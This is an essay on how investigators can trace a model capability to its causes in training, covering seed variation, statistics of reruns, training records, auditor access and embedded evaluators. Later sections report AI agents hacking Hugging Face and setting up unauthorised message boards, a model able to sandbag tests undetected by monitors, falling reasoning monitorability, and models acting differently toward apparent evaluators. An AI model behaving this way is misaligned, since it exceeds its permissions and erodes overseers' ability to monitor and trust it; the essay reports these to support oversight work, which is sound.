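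Studies of longer training haven't settled whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve or makes it more reliable at what it could already solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for an extended period and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these could be gains in reliability. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an earlier project on prolonged training, ProRL, expanded what a model could solve on some coding and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others. Yang tested a later version, trained for 3,000 steps, and found at most three problems that it solved robustly and its base model didn't. Across the models Yang studied, longer training didn't predict a wider range of solvable problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long run because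 its trained model solved 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the base model solved 20. Cancelling may have been a sensible way to save money, but the result is weak evidence of what a longer run with a different recipe would have done.

The disagreement is also partly about what "capability" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that learning to combine known steps reliably counts as gaining a capability. Small gains on each step compound, as they did for answers that needed every token right. On a task of 100 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about three in 100,000 to 37%. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do something it almost never did before.

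No number of failures can prove that the base model lacked a skill, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. An investigator should therefore report how many attempts the model had, and choose that number based on how the skill would be used. Someone looking for software flaws can try thousands of times if a program checks the results, so a 1% success rate may already be a dangerous capability. For a task that allows only one attempt, the change from 1% to 60% is what matters.

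The developer of the debugging model can run the comparison itself, giving the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and the finished model the same tools, output limit and number of attempts. If the earlier checkpoint repairs a hard program 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. In that case the rewards explain why the skill became reliable, and the developer should look for its origin in earlier training. If the earlier checkpoint fails all of 1,000 attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, and the developer should search the outputs saved during reinforcement learning for the first successful repairs and the rewards they received.

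### The records this work needs

An investigator can do this only if the developer kept the right records during training:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The score from each reward, before adding them up, with the version of the scorer | Finding which reward favoured a behaviour, and scoring altered outputs again |
| Sampled outputs, including failures, with their full prompts and checkpoints | Comparing outputs for the same task, and finding the first success |
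| The mixture of tasks at each step, including any filters | Checking whether a skill grew because the tasks changed |
| Which model wrote each reused output, and which dataset it entered | Following a behaviour from one model generation to the next |

If OpenAI had saved only the total score for each output, it could have seen that outputs with creature words scored well, but not that the Nerdy reward was the cause. If it had kept only the best outputs, it would have had too few ordinary answers to compare them with.

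The text from a small run takes up little storage. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 outputs per step. At 4,000 tokens each, 1,000 steps would produce about 3 billion tokens, or roughly 12 gigabytes of text. A frontier run produces far more, but a developer could keep every score and a random sample of the outputs. The sample has to be large enough to include rare behaviour. If one output in 10,000 contains the first signs of a skill, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 will include none of those outputs.

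The record of where reused outputs came from is the easiest of these to lose, because developers filter, rewrite and merge datasets between models. If each example were labeled with the model and training run that produced it, an investigator could remove one model's outputs and retrain without them. Without such labels, an investigator who searches the data for "goblin" can't tell whether a person or an earlier model wrote the examples that contain it.

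## Checking whether the same recipe would produce it again

Even if the developer of the debugging model has kept all these records and traced the skill to the transcripts, all its evidence comes from one training run, and chance may have decided the outcome of that run. With a new seed, the same recipe might produce a model that can't debug, which would mean that the transcripts weren't enough. Models trained without the transcripts might learn to debug anyway, which would mean that the transcripts weren't needed.

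*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a particular trained model, called an artifact, from the procedure that made it. Studying one model supports conclusions about that model, but other developers and regulators usually need conclusions about the procedure, which require several models made in the same way.

### Where the variation comes from

Two training runs with the same seed start from the same weights and use the data in the same order, but they can still end up with slightly different weights because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from left to right, because 100.4 rounds down each time, but to 101 if we add the two small numbers first. Chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel may add the results in whatever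 order they arrive, and that order can vary between runs.

These slight differences grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of variation at a time, training a small image classifier 100 times for each. Whichever source they varied, pairs of finished models disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced roughly as much variation as using a whole new set of starting weights. In one pair that differed only by such a change, the models' accuracy was ten percentage points apart after three passes through the data, although both finished at about 90%.

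Language models give similar results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the variances from the two sources added, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. With only five models per condition the estimates are rough, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight random seeds, and substantial variation remained when the data order stayed the same.

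Developers can remove the numerical differences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that keeps each processor's partial sums separate and then adds them in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that results generally aren't guaranteed to repeat exactly across types of chip or software versions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on different chips can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. An auditor who reruns a recorded recipe on newer hardware may therefore get a different model even if the records are perfect.

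### Able and unable models from one recipe

Variation matters most when a model either learns a skill or doesn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough models to see how the outcomes are distributed:

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding longer numbers than in training | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 attention heads per layer | 200 |
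| Counting over longer ranges than in training | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 |
| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights | 80, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model |

In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. When depth increased to three layers, or width to two heads per layer, some seeds suddenly produced highly successful models. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As size increased further, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen the capability appear abruptly, at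 a size that depended on the seed.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule didn't create the groups.

In the question task, a larger model could also fail more completely. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With one mixture of training data, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. In the counting task, making models wider lowered the chance of success over part of the range of widths, although the successful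 models kept improving.

Training large language models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues started from finished Qwen models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 scored around or above that level. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. A score near zero meant that the model didn't answer in the required format, so the experiment mostly tested whether the models learned that format. The runs also shared nearly all of their starting weights, so they can't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained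 from scratch.

This split did not appear in the loss on the training text, which formed a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, while the loss on MMLU formed clusters. Some of Baherwani and colleagues' small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, which is consistent with this pattern.

### What stays the same across seeds

Researchers have released sets of models that differ only in their seeds, so that others can study this variation without training the models themselves. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-base for two million steps each, which took about four and a half days per copy on 16 specialised chips. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the copies. It beat all 25 on one task and did worse than them on a reading test, perhaps partly because its training had differed slightly. Sellam and colleagues also proposed calculating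 margins of error by repeatedly resampling both the models and the test questions, to account for chance in both training and the choice of questions.

For Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy and the timing of the main phases of learning were largely stable across seeds. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size of 410 million weights, were outliers with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in performance. Statistics of their weights began to look unusual long before their scores fell. But the researchers couldn't reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until the run had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

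Models trained with different seeds can have similar average scores but make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models across seeds. The models grew more alike until about step 256, while learning word frequencies, then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, models ended further apart than they had begun. A skill that depends on rare material may therefore vary more between seeds than a benchmark average does, although the study measured word frequency, not skill frequency. Explanations can also vary between runs, as the rankings of influential passages did.

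The effect of changing a recipe is sometimes stable too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training a model with 3 billion weights on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text raised its average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a similar change in several languages, on models with at least 154 million weights, and found unexpectedly large differences between three identical runs. The two studies used different models and measures, so we can't tell whether size explains the disagreement.

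### What a few runs can establish

If a recipe produces a skill with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. A common convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. After $n$ failures, the highest rate still allowed is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

By the same reasoning, $n$ successes in a row rule out rates below $0.05^{1/n}$.

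| Number of runs | If none has the skill, the rate could be as high as | If all have it, the rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 80 | 4% | 96% |

Ten failures would persuade many people that a recipe can't produce a skill, yet about one run in four might still produce it.

A developer normally completes a frontier run only once. If the finished model has the skill, the result shows only that the recipe produces the skill in more than about 5% of runs. Even this assumes that someone chose the skill before the run. People usually investigate whichever skills appeared, and a developer that tests for 100 unrelated skills, each with a 3% chance of appearing, will find at least one about 95% of the time.

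Showing that the transcripts made a difference requires comparing how often models learn to debug with them and without them. If the transcripts had no effect and every run had an even chance of success, one run with them would succeed and one run without them would fail a quarter of the time. With three runs of each kind, a perfect split in the transcripts' favor would happen by chance at most 1.6% of the time, but six runs of a leading system could cost more than a billion dollars.

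Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve this. Removing the transcripts changes the updates, and if changing one weight can alter the course of training, deleting irrelevant text can too. So the developer still needs multiple control runs, each with random text removed.

### Substitutes for repeating a frontier run

The most obvious substitute is to train many small models with the same recipe. This gives a success rate for the small size, but Zhao and colleagues' results show how that rate can mislead. A small model may lack the capacity to learn the skill, like their one-layer models, which could not count beyond the training range at any width. Or it may be at a size where some runs succeed and others fail, while the frontier model is safely above that range. Some problems also appear only at larger sizes, as with the two outlying Pythia runs. Measuring the share of successful runs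 at several sizes is better because it shows how the share changes with size, though extending that trend to a frontier model remains a guess. The largest set of reruns that van der Wal and colleagues describe consists of ten unreleased models with 7 billion weights.

A developer can also continue training several times from one saved checkpoint, with a different data order each time. This takes much less compute, but all the branches share whatever happened before the split. If $c$ stands for the state a run has reached by then, the rate for the whole recipe is

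$$P(\text{skill}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{skill} \mid c)$$

and the branches measure only the last factor, for one value of $c$. Suppose half of all runs reach a state from which 95% learn to debug, and the other half reach a state from which 5% do. The overall rate is 50%. But a run that succeeded almost certainly passed through the favourable state, so its branches will succeed about 95% of the time.

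*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades rapidly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline. Their image classifiers varied nearly as much when the differences began after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when they began at the start. The studies measured different things, but both suggest that late branches understate the variation between full runs. Branches are more useful for finding out when chance determined the outcome. If half the branches from step 20,000 learn to debug and nearly all those from step 40,000 do, something between those steps made the skill likely.

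Comparing successive generations of a developer's models requires no extra training, because the models already exist. But each generation is usually a single run, and the developer will have changed the data, the model size and much else between generations. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the data and settings held fixed, some seeds gave steady improvement as the counting models grew while others gave a sudden jump. A skill that appears between two generations could likewise be due to chance. If it persists through several more generations, chance becomes a less likely explanation, but a new model trained on its predecessor's outputs may have learned the skill from them.

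Developers can also fit a scaling law to capability scores and check whether the new model's score was to be expected. Biderman and colleagues report that recent work has had some success at forecasting benchmark results. When outcomes split into two groups, however, the average score is

$$\text{average} = q\,m_{\text{able}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{unable}}$$

where $q$ is the share of able models and each $m$ is the average score within a group. If 60% of models score around 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 54%, which no model scores. A curve through the averages could be perfectly accurate and still mislead a developer about its next model. A forecast would have to predict $q$ and the two group scores separately, and estimating $q$ takes many runs at each size.

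### Is the seed just another cause?

These results affect the three readings of the sufficient-cause requirement differently. On the recipe reading, the developer has to repeat the run exactly, which requires deterministic software and usually the same kind of chip. A successful repeat only reproduces the original run, so it can't be used to estimate how often the recipe works.

On the guarantee reading, the failures among Zhao and colleagues' smaller Qwen models refute any claim that the 10% mixture was enough at that size. Chance may no longer matter at the larger model's size, but although all of its runs succeeded, they are still consistent with a failure rate of 4%, or 14% if there were only 20 runs. A frontier capability that the previous model lacked is more likely than an old one to be near its threshold, where guarantees are hardest to defend. The threshold reading fits the evidence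 best because it requires a success rate rather than a guarantee, but a single frontier run can support a rate of only about 5%. Evidence for a higher rate has to come from the substitutes.

For a deterministic run, a defender of the requirement can correctly name the seed as one more cause. But a seed is only a label for billions of random choices, and the same seed gives different choices when the recipe changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Knowing the seed therefore doesn't help predict anything about the next model, and without deterministic arithmetic it may not even be enough to predict a rerun of this one.

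Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a behaviour across many seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. An investigator who wants to know why one run succeeded and its sibling failed could reasonably treat those details as part of the explanation. Their case is much stronger if they can identify the property of the seed that made the run succeed. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, starting the attention heads with a bias towards the right positions let the model learn almost at once. Other developers could look for that kind of cause in their own models.

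The developer of the debugging model could search for such a property by training nine small models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and three data orders. If all three models with one set of weights learn to debug and the other six don't, the developer should examine those weights. If the successes are scattered across the nine models, neither the weights nor the data order alone decided the outcome.

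## What developers and outside auditors cannot see

The developer can train those nine models because it has the recipe for the debugging model. An outside auditor usually doesn't have it and would get stuck much earlier. But missing records and the model's complexity make the work harder for the developer too, and each of these obstacles has a different remedy.

A developer that withholds its logs could release them at any time. If nobody saved a checkpoint between steps 20,000 and 60,000, someone has to rerun those steps, which is possible only if the developer kept what is needed to do so. If the debugging skill depends on thousands of small changes that nobody can summarise, the developer and the auditor both need better methods of analysis, or a question that can be answered in less detail.

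### Whether a short explanation exists

Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy, argues that people may never be able to explain some of what neural networks learn. It relies on an idea of the scientist Stephen Wolfram's, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result, so that anyone who wants to know the outcome has to do about as much work as the process itself. The argument can be set out like this:

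1. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not people can understand it.
2. Many of the computations that would do the job are irreducible, so a search of this kind will probably arrive at one.
3. A compact explanation of a network would be a shortcut, because we could use it to work out what the network does without running it.
4. Therefore a large trained network probably has no compact explanation.

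The same reasoning could apply to the training run. If training is irreducible, we could not predict which skills will appear and when from any description much shorter than the run.

The argument explains why researchers with full access, who can already measure every weight and all the activity in a network, still don't understand most of it. Secrecy and missing records don't account for this. The essay also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggests that most features may be too rare for current methods to isolate.

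The second premise is hard to establish, and the essay presents it partly as an intuition. Induction heads are a counterexample to any claim that training finds only irreducible mechanisms, since a few sentences can describe how they work. They may not be typical, though, because researchers are more likely to find mechanisms that people can understand.

A shortcut to one part of a system's behaviour may be enough for an explanation, but the third premise treats an explanation as a shortcut to everything the system does. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's standard examples, illustrates this. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell. A table with eight entries gives the colour of each cell in the next row, based on the three cells above it. The middle column looks random, and nobody has found a quick way to calculate its millionth cell. But we can say without running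 the rule that after a million steps the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide, because the table always adds one black cell at each edge. We can also predict that an intervention, changing the two entries that add those cells, would stop the original black cell from ever spreading.

Explanations of training can be partial in the same way. Nobody can predict the step at which a Pythia model will learn to copy a string of numbers, but Baherwani and colleagues understood the delay in their artificial tasks well enough to remove it. Hyperdimensional accepts that engineers may make models "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", and warns against regulations that expect perfect explanations.

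The argument does count against reading the sufficient-cause requirement as a demand for a guarantee. A partial explanation leaves room for exceptions, and if training is irreducible, doing the runs may be the only way to rule them out.

### Records that nobody kept

The cost of storage is rarely a good reason for missing checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so 100 checkpoints would need 200 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $4,000 a month at a cloud price of around $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping everything needed to resume training would cost several times more, but that is still very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a run costs.

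Security is a better reason to keep fewer checkpoints, because each one is another copy of the model that someone could steal. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable widely released model when it came out in September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) for it lists checkpoint encryption among its protections.

Conversations with staff can fill some of the gaps. An engineer may remember why the team changed a reward even if nobody wrote it down. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This seems only partly right for causal questions, because staff can point an auditor to the right log but can't tell from memory whether a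 checkpoint had a skill that nobody tested for.

### What each level of access allows

The methods described so far need different things from the developer:

| Access | Methods it allows | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Tests with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts | That the model has the capability, and how reliably |
| Its weights | Ablation, patching between prompts, feature dictionaries | Which parts of the finished model the capability depends on |
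| Intermediate checkpoints | Testing by checkpoint, patching between checkpoints, crosscoders | When the capability appeared and what changed inside the model |
| Training data and logs | Searches for test questions, reward audits, influence functions, MAGIC on short windows | Which data and rewards may have contributed, with estimates of how much |
| The right to order retraining | Removing data or rewards, suppressing a mechanism, repeating runs with new seeds | Whether the capability depends on a suspected cause, and how often the recipe produces it |

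An auditor who can only query a model can't identify what in training caused a capability, and may not be able to measure the capability well. If the developer hides the probabilities of individual tokens, the auditor can't use the smoother scores that show whether a jump is real. The model may also respond differently to auditors. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

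An auditor who has the weights can find a mechanism in the finished model, but a different mechanism may have first produced the skill. For example, the features used to match verbs to subjects changed during training. An auditor who has checkpoints can examine only the ones the developer hands over.

One kind of access doesn't always make up for the lack of another. An auditor who has the training data but not the weights can search the data for test questions but can't calculate influence scores, which require both. The developers of Pythia and Olmo released weights, checkpoints and training data, which is why so much of the evidence about how capabilities form comes from those models.

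### What evaluators received before September 2026

Outside evaluators mostly received finished or nearly finished models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given evaluators early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. The evaluators could have compared these to see whether a capability appeared late in development, but their job was to test for dangerous capabilities.

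METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also received explanations from staff. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final checkpoint and one variant of GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation, along with written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

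None of this was enough to trace a capability to its causes, but it can be enough to find weaknesses in a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. An auditor could similarly check whether the evidence supports a causal account without having to repeat any training.

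### Could METR's August report address causes in training?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR called for independent investigations into why such incidents happen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had reinforced the behaviour. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and use classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

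OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven agreed questions about the incident. None was about how the behaviour arose in training, and earlier incidents during training were also out of scope.

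The investigators' access would not have let them explain why the capability appeared. They had about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts, messages and files show what the models did after training. The investigators couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't collect it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI also redacted some context about how the main model was trained.

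One of the seven questions did concern a possible cause of the agents' behaviour, the test they were taking, but that test was part of their situation and not of their training. The interviews produced one lead about training. Several researchers said that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator with access to training checkpoints could have tested them to find out when that tendency began.

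The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

METR praised OpenAI for sharing more data each time METR asked. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

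### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, which would let them study a capability as it forms.

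By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The arrangements differ in what they reveal about training:

| Evaluator | Subject | Relevant access |
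|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's control, and whether training encourages it | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints and training outputs, and monitoring records |
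| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training runs | Model internals |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results |

Of the announced assessments, Apollo Research's is the most directly concerned with causes, though none of them examines where a capability came from. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls. The team could look for rewards that favour such behaviour, much as OpenAI did for goblins, and test whether it becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next. Such an incentive concerns a propensity rather than a capability, but an investigator with the same access could date a capability and look for its causes.

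In a description quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI lists source code, checkpoints and training data among the things assessors can use, but doesn't mention retraining. Apollo Research will receive computing power for independent tests, and might be able to use it to rerun short parts of training if OpenAI agreed. Without reruns, Apollo could find that a reward favoured some behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would have appeared without that reward.

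METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. If a new model can debug and its predecessor couldn't, METR might find new debugging transcripts in the training data but couldn't check whether a change in architecture also contributed.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to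 deepen its relationships with the organisations.

Those internal messages could matter a great deal for causal work, since they may be the only place where an engineer explained why the team changed a reward halfway through a run. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further term that lets Apollo Research say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

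### What developers say they understand

Developers don't claim to understand their models fully. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that checking models' alignment "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its ability to understand models must stay ahead of their capabilities, which sets a goal without claiming to have reached it.

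Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, but it is becoming a less reliable source of information. OpenAI uses the word monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The *Safety overview* says Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and notes that most of this evidence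 comes from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this wasn't intentional. So at least two things changed between Sol and Astra, the model's ability to control its written reasoning and its tendency to write reasoning out, and each needs its own causal explanation. The *Safety overview* doesn't say what in training caused either change.

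Some researchers worry that changes in architecture will make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Mills notes that OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique made Astra's thinking less transparent.

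Even perfectly honest written reasoning would reveal little about how a model acquired a skill. Training changes the weights without giving the model a record of which text or reward changed them. A model fixing a bug might write "the loop runs one step too far", which could help us understand that fix. But if we asked where it learned to spot such errors, it could only offer a plausible guess.

Written reasoning can still provide clues. If it includes the name of a test, the model may have seen that test in training. If it shows the model guessing at one checkpoint and using error messages at a later one, investigators can date the change and examine the rewards given around that time. They lose these clues when monitorability falls, but they can still use checkpoint tests, patching and retraining, which don't depend on what the model writes.

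### Trade secrets, stolen weights and private data

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take information to rivals. For many safety tests, a developer can share the results and keep its methods private. It is much harder to explain why a capability appeared without revealing secrets, because the most likely causes are the data mixture, rewards and architecture, which are also valuable secrets.

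The security argument is strongest for the most capable models. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole its weights would have that ability, and giving more people and machines access to checkpoints creates more opportunities for theft. Privacy is also a concern because training data can include personal information, and logs of a model in use can include customers' conversations. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data.

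These arguments mostly support restricting copies, and auditors can do a lot without taking any. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment at its offices. In the August investigation, METR worked directly with only 1.2 million of about 20 million stored entries. It examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher to check that they didn't contain intentional messages. An auditor could similarly write a program that counts debugging transcripts in the training data, have the developer run it, and receive only the totals.

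Retraining could work this way too. The auditor specifies two reruns, one without the transcripts and one without an equal amount of random text, and the developer provides the resulting models, labeled A and B. Staff who don't know which is which then test both. The auditor doesn't need to see the data or the weights, but does need a way to check that the developer removed the specified text.

t3n (2026) reports that AI companies usually keep measurements of their systems' progress strictly secret, and that OpenAI has now published some of its own for the first time. Outsiders could use scores for each checkpoint to work out when a capability appeared, and these scores would reveal much less about how the model was trained than the training data would.

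The hardest disputes are over what evaluators can publish. Reuters saw one contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic now says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redactions would do little harm. If the developer of the debugging model refused to name the transcripts, an auditor could still report that removing one undisclosed kind of data cut the share of successful runs from 75% to 15%. Readers would learn that the auditor had tested a cause and how much difference it made, but other developers wouldn't know which data to leave out.

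## Writing an account that its author can be held to

Suppose the developer of the debugging model publishes this explanation: "The model learned to debug as a result of improvements to our training data." This may be true, but nobody could disprove it if it were false, because it doesn't name the data or say whether the model would have lacked the skill without them. If a rerun without the transcripts still produced a model that could debug, the developer could reply that it had meant some other improvement.

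To be accountable, the developer has to commit to a particular cause and a standard of causation, and say in advance what result would count against the claim. Someone also has to be responsible for correcting the account if it turns out to be wrong.

### A form that an auditor can check

The form below does this in nine lines, using the invented numbers from the debugging example:

| Line | Developer's entry | Auditor's check |
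|---|---|---|
| Capability | Repairs 70% of newly written broken programs, with one attempt each and a tool for running code | Repeat the test, and give the previous model the same tool |
| Date | Fails at step 60,000 and passes at step 61,000 | Test both checkpoints |
| Cause | Debugging transcripts, compared with the same recipe without them | Confirm that the model trained on them before step 61,000 |
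| Standard | Contributing cause: they raise the share of runs that learn to debug | Check that no press release claims more |
| Evidence | 15 of 20 small models learned to debug with the transcripts and 3 of 20 without | Ask for all the runs, including any the team abandoned |
| Alternatives | Leaked test programs: excluded by writing new ones. Better use of tools: not excluded | Look for rivals missing from the list |
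| Prediction | Of 20 new small models trained without transcripts, at most 8 will learn to debug | Watch the runs, or order them |
| Withheld | The source of the transcripts, which the auditor has seen | Say whether this limits the conclusion |
| Answerable | A named research director, who will publish a correction within 30 days if the prediction fails | Confirm that this person can obtain the records |

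The developer takes a real risk by making this prediction. If the transcripts made no difference and 75% of runs learned to debug anyway, the chance that 8 or fewer of the 20 models would learn to debug would be only about 1 in 1,000. A vaguer prediction, such as "some models will do worse", would almost certainly have come true.

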